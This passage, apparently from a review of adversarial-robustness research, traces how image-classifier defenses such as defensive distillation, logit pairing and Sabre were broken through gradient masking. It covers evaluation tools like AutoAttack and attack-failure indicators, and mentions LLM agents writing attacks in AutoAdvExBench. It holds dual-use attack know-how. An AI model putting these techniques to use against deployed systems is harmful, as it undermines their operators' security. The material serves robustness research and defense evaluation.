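where g is the correct class's output minus the wrong class's, L is the largest gradient of that difference within a distance R of the image, and R is also the highest score possible. If the lead is 10 and no nearby gradient exceeds 20, the image has to move by at least 0.5. The true L is not available, so CLEVER measures gradients at random points near the image and extrapolates to the maximum with statistics for extreme values.

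Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, pointed out that CLEVER, a score computed from measured gradients, has the same weakness as gradient-based attacks. His example puts a staircase function in front of an ordinary network, rounding every pixel to one of about 255 levels. Image files already have that precision, so the predictions hardly change. But every random point lands on a flat step, so CLEVER measures a gradient of zero and gives a vulnerable network the best score. The theory behind CLEVER excludes functions with jumps, so he also gave a version that replaces the jumps with very steep ramps. The theory allows these ramps, and random points almost never land on them. He added that saturated sigmoid neurons, as in Brendel and Bethge's networks, could have the same effect, and that the method doesn't warn the user when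 this happens.

Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *On Extensions of CLEVER*, defended the CLEVER score, which they had helped devise. They compute it from logits, sample many points around each image, and can use BPDA where a defense includes rounding. They tested it on an ImageNet network with two such defenses. For random targets, neither defense raised the average score, which was 0.356 without a defense, 0.262 when the defense cut each color value from 8 bits to 3, and 0.278 with JPEG compression.

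Computing the score from logits deals with defensive distillation. If distillation makes the logits 83 times as large, g and L both grow 83-fold and their ratio stays the same. If the score were computed from probabilities, it would often be R, because g would be almost 1 and every measured gradient almost 0. Weng and colleagues say that using logits also deals with the sigmoid neurons in Goodfellow's objection, but it does not, because those neurons come before the logits. BPDA helps only a user who already knows which step hides the gradient. Goodfellow had granted that much in April. His complaint was about the user who doesn't know, and the reply doesn't address it.

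### Logit pairing and the bumpy loss

The same argument was soon made against a defense of Goodfellow's own. In *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (March 2018), he, Kannan and Kurakin had proposed training a network to give an image and its adversarial version similar logits. They claimed a state-of-the-art accuracy of 27.9% on ImageNet under a targeted attack that could change each color value by up to 16 levels out of 255, compared with 1.5% for ordinary adversarial training.

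Kannan and colleagues had tested adversarial logit pairing with PGD, a strong attack, but by default their code stopped after 20 steps. In *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018) found that 100 steps already lowered the accuracy considerably. With up to 1,000 steps, accuracy fell to 0.6%, and the network gave the label the attacker had chosen for 98.6% of the images. Kannan and colleagues accepted this result for the network they had released, but said the published figure came from other, unreleased networks.

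The shape of the loss around the image makes this defense harder to attack. Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss and sometimes found a bumpier surface than on an ordinary network, so the steepest direction at one point is a poor guide to where the loss is high further away. The gradient is correct at every point and no number rounds to zero, so switching to logits or a wider number format would not help. The attacker needs more steps and more starting points.

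Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018), in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, measured how many. They also tested two cheaper methods from the same paper: clean logit pairing, which pairs unaltered images, and logit squeezing, which keeps the logits small. On MNIST, with pixel changes of up to 0.3, PGD left these accuracies (in %):

| Training method | 40 small steps, one start | 200 large steps, one start | 200 large steps, 10,000 starts |
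|---|---|---|---|
| Clean logit pairing | 62.4 | 29.1 | 4.1 |
| Logit squeezing | 70.6 | 39.0 | 5.0 |
| Adversarial logit pairing | 96.0 | 93.8 | 88.9 |
| Adversarial training | 95.2 | 92.7 | 88.0 |

The strongest attack could take two million steps per image. Few evaluations could run that many, but weaker attacks would have made logit squeezing look somewhat more robust than it was. Logit squeezing also shows the risk of checking a new defense for the symptom of the last failure. Distilled networks had unusually large logits, so anyone who treated large logits as the sign of gradient masking would have passed a network trained to have small ones.

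Adversarial logit pairing itself did better than Engstrom and colleagues' result suggests. On MNIST it matched adversarial training even under the strongest attack, and on CIFAR-10 it kept 10.7% accuracy, against 7.3% for the better of two versions of adversarial training. Mosbach and colleagues do not rule out that part of this advantage is also due to gradient masking. They could not settle such questions with SPSA, an attack that estimates slopes from the network's outputs instead of computing gradients, because it left logit squeezing with 54.1% accuracy.

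### Sabre, 2024

In 2024 the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, where defensive distillation had appeared eight years earlier, accepted a defense called Sabre. It filters an image before an adversarially trained network classifies it. According to the Sabre paper, the defense cut the success rate of the best attacks on CIFAR-10 from 29% to 11%. Carlini (2024), in *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, broke the defense by changing one line of the evaluation code. Sabre's creators, Diallo and Patras, revised their code three times in response, and Carlini broke each revision.

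| Version of Sabre | What misled the attack | Carlini's change | CIFAR-10 accuracy under attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | BPDA around a filter that already had a usable gradient | Remove BPDA | 0 |
| First revision | A rounding function whose gradient pointed the wrong way | Add BPDA | 0 |
| Second revision | Rounding with a gradient of zero | Skip the rounding while computing the attack | 0 |
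| Third revision | A gradient that pointed the wrong way, for unknown reasons | Reverse every step | 4 |

The original version is the oddest of these cases because BPDA, the standard workaround for hidden gradients, was what hid them. BPDA replaced the filter's real gradient with a crude approximation, which the attack then followed. The fault lay only in the test, and an attacker who differentiated the filter directly would have met no obstacle. In distillation, by contrast, the deployed network itself produces the useless gradients. The wrong-way gradients in the later versions are worse than vanishing ones for an attack that follows them, because each step leads away from the adversarial examples.

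The attack succeeded against the first revision only 21% of the time on MNIST. That revision rounded every pixel to 0 or 1. A change of up to 0.3 cannot push a black pixel past the halfway point, and MNIST has few gray pixels. The protection is real, but it comes from the rounding and the nearly binary images. Carlini notes that a 2017 paper had reported better results with rounding alone.

Diallo and Patras replied that they had considered attacks designed against their defense to be outside the paper's scope. They also addressed the accuracy of 92.66% at ε = 0.5, a limit at which an attacker can turn any image uniform gray. They agreed that such perturbations exist in theory, but wrote that "this does not guarantee that any attack method would find such perturbations". This repeats the 2015 mistake of confusing a failed attack with the absence of an adversarial example.

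### Masking without a defense, 2025

Gradients can also vanish without a deliberate defense. In *Busting the Paper Ballot*, Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025) trained networks to detect whether a voter had filled in a bubble on a paper ballot. PGD and two related attacks failed on the three convolutional networks, even though these had ordinary training. Some images were still classified correctly when the attack could change the pixels without limit. The attacks failed because numerical instability caused the gradients to be computed as 0.

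This is the later case closest to defensive distillation. The repair was also similar. It was an attack whose objective is a difference between logits, which Mahmood and colleagues describe as an untargeted relative of Carlini and Wagner's. Filled bubbles are easy to tell from empty ones, and on an easy task training can keep reducing the loss by enlarging the logits long after the network has stopped making mistakes. If that happened here, the networks saturated without any change of temperature. A team that ran only the standard attacks would have concluded that the networks were safe for counting votes.

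Some recent work tests whether apparent robustness comes from hidden gradients. *Keep It Real* (2025) uses BPDA and other adaptive attacks to test defenses that compress an image before classifying it. One compression model, Hyperprior, lost nearly all its apparent robustness, while models that rebuild more realistic images lost only a little. *Adversarial Attacks in Weight-Space Classifiers* (2025) studies classifiers that take as input the weights of a small network fitted to the image, instead of its pixels. BPDA reduced their accuracy to 9% on MNIST at one setting, and the paper attributes the drop to obfuscated gradients. It still calls these classifiers inherently robust to gradient-based attacks, which is hard to reconcile with that result because BPDA is a gradient-based attack.

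Privacy defenses have had the same problem. Model inversion attacks try to reconstruct training images from a trained network. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) reports that researchers had tested defenses against these attacks using only fixed attacks and settings, even though the defenses change the gradients that the attacks use. Attacks with simple adaptations to the defenses recovered substantially more private data.

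### Defensive distillation in recent papers

Researchers still cite defensive distillation, but they more often list it among other defenses than test it. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) repeats the main results of the original evaluation, although Carlini and Wagner's attacks had made them obsolete by August 2016. The survey calls the fall in attack success a "remarkable improvement" and attributes it to smaller gradients.

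*Enhancing Adversarial Robustness in Network Intrusion Detection* (2026), which covers classifiers that look for attacks in network traffic, lists defensive distillation alongside adversarial training and ensembles in its review of defenses. It says that Papernot and colleagues proposed the method to reduce a model's sensitivity to changes in its input, though that effect was not an established result.

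*Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey of systems that learn by trial and error, cites Carlini's criticism but concludes that defensive distillation is effective, though insufficient without adversarial training or detection. This understates the problem, because the defense failed on every image in Carlini and Wagner's tests. Including distillation in a combination of defenses doesn't show that it contributes anything. The survey also suggests that distillation may be vulnerable to attacks that do not use gradients. Some of those attacks do work, but the most damaging ones, the modified JSMA and the C&W attacks, use gradients throughout.

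In *Black-Box Evasion Attacks on Data-Driven Open RAN Apps* (2025), Gajjar and colleagues tested defensive distillation on an app that classifies radio spectrograms. The app was built for Open RAN, a design for cellular networks in which software from different suppliers helps control the radio equipment. Their attack trains a surrogate network and transfers adversarial examples from it to the target app. They report that the attack overcame distillation, which changed their measure of the attack's effect by only 0.05, compared with 0.11 for adversarial training. Distillation reduced targeted success more than adversarial training did when the changes to the input were small, but its results varied when the changes were larger.

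Gajjar and colleagues did not design this attack around distillation, so it was not adaptive in the usual sense. That matters little for this defense, because saturation cannot stop a transfer attack. The small benefit that remains is more believable than anything JSMA-F could have shown. The comparison with adversarial training is less fair, because the defender trained on examples from DenseNet121, the same kind of surrogate the attacker used.

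## How to tell a robust model from a failed attack, 2017 to 2026

Carlini and Wagner ended their July 2016 critique of distillation by advising people who design defenses to find out why an attack fails and to look for an argument that nobody can adapt it to succeed. The advice is sound but says little about how to follow it, and many later defenses failed because their designers had not scrutinized them this way. Researchers have since worked out more specific remedies, the first of which concerns the loss that the attack optimizes.

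### A loss that ignores the scale of the logits

The C&W attacks avoid the softmax by using the difference between two logits. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, proposed a loss that doesn't depend on the scale of the logits at all. For an image whose correct class is y, their difference of logits ratio (DLR) is

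DLR = −(z_y − maxᵢ≠y zᵢ) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎),

where z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the largest and third-largest logits. The attacker tries to raise this number, which is positive only when the network misclassifies the image. Adding the same amount to every logit changes neither difference. Multiplying every logit by c multiplies both differences by c, which cancels. For the three-class network with logits 5, 0 and −3, the DLR is −5/8, or −0.625. With logits of 500, 0 and −300 it is −500/800, which is the same number.

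The gradients behave in the same way. The table continues the earlier example, in which brightening pixel p raises the second class's logit at a rate of 0.3 and lowers the first's at a rate of 0.2. In the enlarged network, all rates are 100 times as large.

| Loss | Gradient for p, logits 5, 0, −3 | Gradient for p, logits 500, 0, −300 (32-bit) |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, correct label | 0.0034 | 0 |
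| Logit difference | 0.50 | 50 |
| DLR | 0.047 | 0.047 |

The denominator uses the third-largest logit because using the second-largest would make the ratio −1 for every correctly classified image. DLR therefore needs at least three classes and would not work on a two-class network like the one Katzir and Elovici studied.

To show how much the scale of the logits can matter, Croce and Hein divided the logits of a defended CIFAR-10 network by 1, 10, 100 and 1,000, and ran PGD with the cross-entropy loss each time. With the original logits, almost every entry of the gradient was zero, and in their full comparison PGD lowered the accuracy only from 81.30% to 78.94% at every step size they tried. Dividing the logits gave a far more accurate estimate of the network's robustness, and their strongest combination of attacks lowered the accuracy to 40.22%. The network's designers had reported 43.17%,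 so their own test had evidently avoided most of the problem.

On this network the plain logit difference worked slightly better than DLR, reducing accuracy to about 40% compared with 44.5%. Using the logits is enough to avoid the saturated softmax, and scale invariance adds little against that problem. Croce and Hein point out that extreme rescaling could in principle mask the gradient of a logit difference too. But their L∞ attack uses only the sign of the gradient, so in 32-bit arithmetic a defender would have to shrink the logits by a factor of very roughly 10⁴⁰ to mask it.

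DLR is more useful as a safeguard against other faults. Across 43 networks trained to resist L∞ attacks, the same attack reduced average accuracy to 54.00% with cross-entropy, 49.46% with the logit difference and 48.53% with DLR. On individual networks, the logit difference was up to 21 percentage points worse than DLR and never more than 5 points better.

Yu and colleagues' rescaled PGD keeps the cross-entropy loss but rescales the logits to limit rounding error. It extends an earlier loss, MIFPE (Minimize the Impact of Floating Point Error). They analyze targeted and untargeted attacks separately, both before and after the attack succeeds.

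The number format also matters. Croce and Hein mention a proposal to train networks in 16-bit arithmetic, where the smallest positive number is about 6 × 10⁻⁸. In that format, a probability rounds to zero once its logit is about 17 below the largest, compared with 104 in the 32-bit format. An ordinary confident network can easily have a gap of 17.

### Four attacks with fixed settings

Croce and Hein built AutoAttack, a standard test, from four attacks. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their step size automatically, one using the cross-entropy loss and the other a targeted form of the DLR loss. The third, FAB, searches for the smallest change that crosses a boundary between classes. The fourth, Square Attack, is a random search that uses only the network's output scores. The user doesn't choose any settings, and an image counts as broken if any of the four attacks succeeds on it.

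AutoAttack lowered accuracy below what the designers had reported for 48 of 49 networks from published defenses that don't use randomness. The gap was more than 10 percentage points for 13 networks and more than 30 for 8. For the remaining network, accuracy under AutoAttack was 0.03 points higher than the published figure, which had taken 180 restarts of a 200-step attack.

Four of the CIFAR-10 networks show why a single attack is not enough. The entries are percentage accuracies under attack, with pixel changes limited to about 8/255.

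| Network | Reported by its designers | PGD, cross-entropy | PGD, targeted DLR | FAB | Square Attack | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 47.04 | 44.75 | 44.28 | 44.75 | 53.10 | 44.04 |
| Network from the rescaling test | 43.17 | 79.67 | 41.16 | 40.73 | 47.99 | 40.22 |
| A replacement for the usual training loss | 31.4 | 89.48 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 35.82 | 0.00 |
| k-winners-take-all | 52.4 | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 |

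On the adversarially trained network, accuracies under the three gradient-based attacks are within half a percentage point of each other, and the random search is less effective, as expected. The k-winners-take-all network keeps only the largest outputs of each layer, so its output jumps abruptly as the input changes. FAB failed on every image for this network, while the random search was more effective than every gradient-based attack. A longer random search lowered the accuracy to 8.0% on 500 images, so the 18.50% accuracy under the combined attacks had overstated the network's robustness.

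Croce and Hein do not present AutoAttack as the last word. They recommend it as the minimum test for a new defense.

### Checks on the 2015 evaluation

Even with a better attack, a tester can't be sure that it worked as intended. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) collects checks for this. Its nine authors include Papernot, Brendel and Goodfellow. Most of the checks compare the results of two attacks when one must be at least as strong as the other. For example, an attack that may change more pixels cannot be weaker than one that may change fewer, and an attacker with full access to the model can do anything that an attacker without access can.

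Nobody had written these checks down in 2015, but they are easy to apply to the evaluation of defensive distillation in hindsight.

| Check | What the 2015 evaluation contained | Would it have raised an alarm? |
|---|---|---|
| The gradients are not zero | At T = 100, a mean gradient below 10⁻⁴⁰ on 7,908 of 10,000 CIFAR-10 images | Yes |
| An attack with no limit always succeeds | A limit of 112 changed pixels or color values | Almost certainly |
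| Transfer attacks do no better than direct ones | No transfer attack | Yes, judging by the 2016 results |
| Gradient-free attacks do no better than gradient-based ones | No gradient-free attack | Only if the attack ignored the probabilities |
| Weakening the defense restores the attack | 91% success on MNIST at T = 1 | No |

Papernot and colleagues had made the measurement in the top row themselves, but took it as evidence that the defense worked.

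An unlimited attack is expected to succeed every time because an attacker who may change everything can replace the image with one from another class. This reasoning does not hold for JSMA on MNIST, because JSMA only turns pixels white and so cannot turn an 8 into a clean 1. Still, unlimited JSMA had reached all 90 of its targets on an undefended network, so 100% was a fair standard. On a saturated network, where all its scores are zero, JSMA-F either stops or turns arbitrary pixels white, so it would be unlikely to reach nine different targets. If the success rate had instead climbed to 100% a little beyond 112 pixels, Papernot and colleagues would have learned that the limit had caused their low success rates.

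Carlini and colleagues also advise testers to report distances for an unlimited attack and success rates for a limited one. The claimed gain of 790% was contrary to this advice because it was calculated from average distances for a limited attack.

A transfer test would have been the easiest test to add in 2015. Papernot and colleagues already had the undistilled networks, so they could have made adversarial images on one of them and tested those images on the distilled network. JSMA's images barely reach the target class, so they transfer poorly. But the direct attack on the distilled network had succeeded only 4 times in 900, and even a poor transfer rate would probably have been higher.

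Many gradient-free attacks estimate gradients from small changes in the network's probabilities. On a saturated network these probabilities stay at exactly 1 and 0, so the estimates are as useless as computed gradients. An attack that uses only the predicted class avoids this problem because it follows the decision boundary. Carlini and colleagues suggest the Boundary Attack, published in 2017, which often performs nearly as well as the best gradient-based attacks but needs many more queries.

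Carlini and colleagues recommend setting a defense's constants to values that make it ineffective and confirming that the attack then works. Papernot and colleagues did this when they trained networks at T = 1, and the attack worked. This ruled out a broken attack program, but it also gave false reassurance, because it made the attack's later failures at high temperature look like real robustness. A more revealing test would have changed only the temperature of the finished network, which restores the gradients without changing any prediction.

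Another recommendation is to run both targeted and untargeted attacks. Following it would have cast doubt on the FGSM result of July 2016, because targeted FGSM fooled distilled networks in later experiments.

Carlini and colleagues warn that passing their 2019 checklist is neither necessary nor sufficient, since useless defenses could probably satisfy every item and some of the strongest known defenses don't. *Understanding the Error in Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a 2021 paper, objects that the procedure relies mainly on human experience, so the robustness it measures may not be the true robustness.

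### Indicators of attack failure

Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, turned several of these checks into a program. It watches an attack while it runs and raises six possible alarms:

1. The gradient is zero, or the program can't compute it.
2. The loss differs by 10% or more, on average, at random points very close to the image.
3. The attack found an adversarial example on the way but returned a different image.
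4. The loss was still improving noticeably in the last ten steps.
5. The result fools the substitute that the attacker used but not the defended network.
6. The attack fails even with no limit on the changes.

They tested the program on defensive distillation, using 100 test images and an MNIST network they had distilled themselves. They call their first attack a replication of the original evaluation, but it used PGD, which can change every pixel slightly, whereas the 2015 test used JSMA.

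| Attack | Accuracy under attack (%) | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, cross-entropy | 95 | 1 and 6 |
| PGD with automatic step size, cross-entropy | 99 | 1 and 6 |
| PGD with automatic step size, DLR | 0 | none |
| PGD on the logits | 1 | none |

Adjusting the step size did not help while the loss still passed through the softmax, but changing the loss broke the defense completely. The program had flagged both failed attacks. For its sixth alarm, it tested the attacks on ten images with no limit on how much they could change each image, and they still failed on all ten.

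(The paper gives the limit for each pixel as 0.3 in one place and 0.5 in another. At 0.5, where uniform gray is within reach, an accuracy of 95% would have deserved an alarm of its own.)

The second and fourth alarms did not trigger because the variation in the loss at nearby points and its improvement in the last steps were both exactly zero. The fourth alarm triggers only when the loss is still improving, so it can't distinguish an attack that has finished from one that never started. A tester who checked only for convergence would have accepted the distillation result.

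The third alarm concerns the attack software. Pintor and colleagues found that the PGD programs in four widely used libraries, CleverHans, ART, Foolbox and Torchattacks, return the last image they reach even if an earlier one fooled the network. Any defense tested with them may therefore look somewhat more robust than it is. Keeping the best image found so far fixes the problem.

The sixth alarm is harder to interpret on networks that seem robust. Pintor and colleagues ran the two automatic attacks on six recent defenses, and the alarm went off for every one, on between 2 and 10 of the 10 images tested. They call all six evaluations unreliable. The alarm shows that the attacks got stuck somewhere, but Pintor and colleagues did not find a stronger attack on these networks, so their results don't show whether the reported accuracies are far too high or almost right.

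They caution that a different attack may still succeed even if no warning sign appears, just as a program that passes its tests may still contain bugs.

### Adaptive attacks and the problem of a common standard

None of these tools replaces an attack designed for the particular defense. Carlini and colleagues wrote in 2019 that a test without one is "of very limited utility". They also argue that the attacker should have access to the whole defense, except for small secrets that the defender can easily replace and nobody can extract by querying the network, such as fresh random numbers for each image.

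By 2020 most designers had accepted in principle that they should test a defense with attacks adapted to it. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) examined thirteen defenses from leading machine learning conferences whose designers had tried to do this, and circumvented all thirteen. Some of their methods worked on more than one defense, but none would have worked on all of them, and they concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated.

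Adaptive tests make defenses hard to compare because the results depend on the skill and persistence of the tester, who is usually also the designer and has little reason to want the attack to succeed. If one team tests its defense with a clever attack and another with a clumsy one, the second defense will look better. Croce and Hein observed that even papers that tried to follow the 2019 guidelines sometimes tested their defenses badly, and they blamed the lack of a procedure that works without tuning. They thought the field needed a test that gives the same result whoever runs it.

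Pintor and colleagues' results on seven defenses with doubtful or disputed evaluations show how much such a test can reveal. The table compares the better of the two automatic PGD attacks with an attack repaired by hand.

| Defense | Accuracy under the better automatic attack (%) | Accuracy under the repaired attack (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | 0 | 1 |
| Ensemble of diverse networks | 0 | 0 |
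| Rejection class for unusual inputs | 2 | 3 |
| Detector based on nearby predictions | 3 | 1 |
| Random input transformations | 12 | 0 |
| k-winners-take-all | 28 | 9 |
| JPEG compression with a misleading output layer | 51 | 1 |

The automatic attacks broke the first four defenses on their own. They did worse when the defense was random, had many discontinuities, or contained a step with no usable derivative, because no choice of loss or step size can fix those problems. The full AutoAttack might have done somewhat better, since it includes FAB and Square Attack, which Pintor and colleagues left out. DLR also had its own failures, leaving 68% accuracy on the detector and 20% on the defense with a rejection class, where the scores for unusual images are nearly equal and the denominator of the ratio becomes extremely small.

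Defensive distillation is one of the easier defenses to break. A standard attack with a suitable loss breaks it, even if the attacker doesn't know the defense is there. The lack of an adaptive attack mattered so much in 2015 because the standard attack of the time used a loss with a flat region.

Pintor and colleagues tried to measure adaptivity with their fifth alarm, which goes off when an attack targets a poor substitute for the defense. It would not have gone off in 2015, because Papernot and colleagues attacked the real distilled network from end to end, although they used the wrong derivatives.

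Testing by hand is also slow. For their study of the ICLR 2018 defenses, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner spent five times as long rebuilding the defenses as attacking them, according to the 2019 guidelines, which therefore urge designers to release their code and trained networks. The guidelines estimate that only one paper re-examines existing defenses for every ten that propose new ones. They also recommend citing a broken defense at its corrected accuracy, but recent surveys still repeat the 2015 figures for distillation.

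### Measuring few-pixel robustness now

AutoAttack and most of the tests above limit the size of each pixel's change or the total L2 distance. Defensive distillation was claimed to resist attacks that change few pixels by any amount, and Carlini and colleagues say that an attack breaks a defense only if it stays within the limits stated for that defense. The L∞ test by Pintor and colleagues is therefore good evidence about the gradients but doesn't address the original few-pixel claim, which the C&W L0 attack does.

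Current few-pixel attacks are of two kinds. Some limit the number of pixels that can be changed and are measured by how often they succeed, as in the 2015 evaluation, which set the limit at 112. Others, like the C&W L0 attack, look for the smallest number of changed pixels that works.

In *Sparse-RS*, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) test robustness to changes in a fixed number of pixels, using a random search that needs only the network's output scores. They report that the untargeted version of this attack beat every other few-pixel attack they tested on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, including attacks with full access to the network.

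A simpler explanation for this result than gradient masking is that the gradient-based few-pixel attacks of the time were weak, since gradients poorly predict the effect of large changes to single pixels. A gradient-free attack beating a gradient-based one is a reliable sign of masking only when the gradient-based attack is strong, which is easier to achieve for L2 and L∞ than for L0. A tester who measures few-pixel robustness should therefore always include a random search, as Sparse-AutoAttack does.

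*Sparse-PGD* (2024) adapts PGD to attacks that limit the number of changed pixels. Ordinary PGD takes a step and then moves the image back to the nearest permitted one. This works well when the permitted images form a convex set, meaning that every image on the line between two permitted images is also permitted. A limit on the number of changed pixels doesn't produce a convex set. For example, if only one pixel may change, an image that changes pixel A and another that changes pixel B are both permitted, but the image halfway between them changes both pixels and is not. According to *Sparse-PGD*, earlier attacks either could not control the number of changed pixels or took too much computation for adversarial training. The new attack handles both scattered pixels and patches.

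*σ-zero* (2024) searches for the fewest pixel changes that make the network choose any wrong class. The number of changed pixels, or L0 count, has no useful slope for gradient descent to follow, so the attack replaces it with a smooth approximation, such as the sum over all pixels of δ²/(δ² + σ), where δ is the change to a pixel and σ = 0.001. Each term is 0 for an unchanged pixel, 0.09 for a change of 0.01 and 0.98 for a change of 0.2, so the sum is close to the true count when every change is either zero or large. The attack alternates between fooling the network and, once it has done so, reducing the approximate count. The C&W L0 attack, by contrast, had to run a complete L2 attack for each round of pixels it removed.

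Papers that introduce a new attack tend to report that it beats earlier ones. *AttackBench* (2024) attributes this partly to comparisons with unequal settings and amounts of computation. It compares more than 100 implementations of gradient-based attacks, in over 800 configurations, under the same conditions, and finds that very few outperform all their competitors. It also reports bugs that keep many attacks from finding better solutions or from running at all. The benchmark covers CIFAR-10 and ImageNet but not MNIST, where distillation had its most striking success.

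Carlini and colleagues say that simple attacks such as JSMA can still be useful for testing a defense "if applied correctly", and they cite the repaired version of JSMA from July 2016 as an example. They add that such attacks require more care and are easier to get wrong than a slower gradient-based attack run for many steps.

### Handing the work to a program

AutoAttack applies the same four attacks to every network. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) uses a program to select the combination. The program starts with no attacks and repeatedly adds the one that improves the result most per extra step of computation. Another method, Adaptive AutoAttack, tries many loss functions and settings on each defense. Pintor and colleagues report that Adaptive AutoAttack beats AutoAttack by some margin but needs much more computation. Both programs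 can only combine parts that someone has already written, so they may still fail against an unfamiliar defense.

Language models might go further, because they can read a defense's code and write a new attack. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this in *AutoAdvExBench* on published defenses and on simpler ones resembling homework exercises. Their best agent broke 75% of the exercises but only 13% of the published defenses. A stronger language model broke 54% of the exercises and 21% of the published defenses.

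An agent's score on the exercises was thus a poor guide to its performance on real research code. The figures date from March 2025, and language models have improved too much since then for the figures to be a useful estimate of current performance. Still, these results qualify the claim by Tramèr and colleagues that adaptive attacks can't be automated, since an agent that breaks a fifth of real defenses already automates some of that work. But when an agent's attack fails, someone still has to find out why, just as with a failed JSMA run.

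### Certified bounds

All these tests give upper bounds on robustness, and a lower bound needs a proof, called a certificate. For one of the networks that Croce and Hein tested, both bounds are known. Its designers had proved that it classifies at least 93.32% of the MNIST test images correctly under any change of up to 0.3 per pixel. AutoAttack lowered its accuracy to 93.96%, so its true accuracy under such changes lies within a range of 0.64 percentage points. It was also the most resistant of the nine networks that Croce and Hein attacked on MNIST.

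Such a narrow range is unusual. Carlini and colleagues explain that the methods available in 2019 mostly worked on networks designed to make the proof possible, and that proofs for ordinary networks of even modest size often took too much computation. Networks without a certificate often had far higher estimated robustness than networks with one. A certificate also covers only the images that someone has checked.

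The survey *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) lists Shadow Attack as an attack that breaks certified defenses. A correct proof holds within its stated distance from the original image, so such an attack has to exploit something the proof doesn't cover, such as images farther away that still look unchanged to a person.

Choosing between proving a model robust and testing it with attacks was still not easy by 2026. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) says that adversarial training still holds up in tests, but that it scales poorly to large models, lowers ordinary accuracy and doesn't carry over from one kind of attack to another. It finds no defense that scales, offers guarantees and is robust in practice.

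The simplest way to certify a network against few-pixel attacks on a small image is to test every possible change. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, each with 255 other possible values, so there are 784 × 255 = 199,920 ways to change one pixel. If none of them changes the predicted class, an attacker must change at least two pixels to fool the network on that image. Checking every pair takes about 20 billion images, or five and a half hours at a million images per second. Carlini and Wagner's L0 attack needed to change about ten pixels to fool the distilled MNIST network when it could choose the easiest target class. There are more than 10⁴⁶ ways to change ten pixels, which is too many to test.
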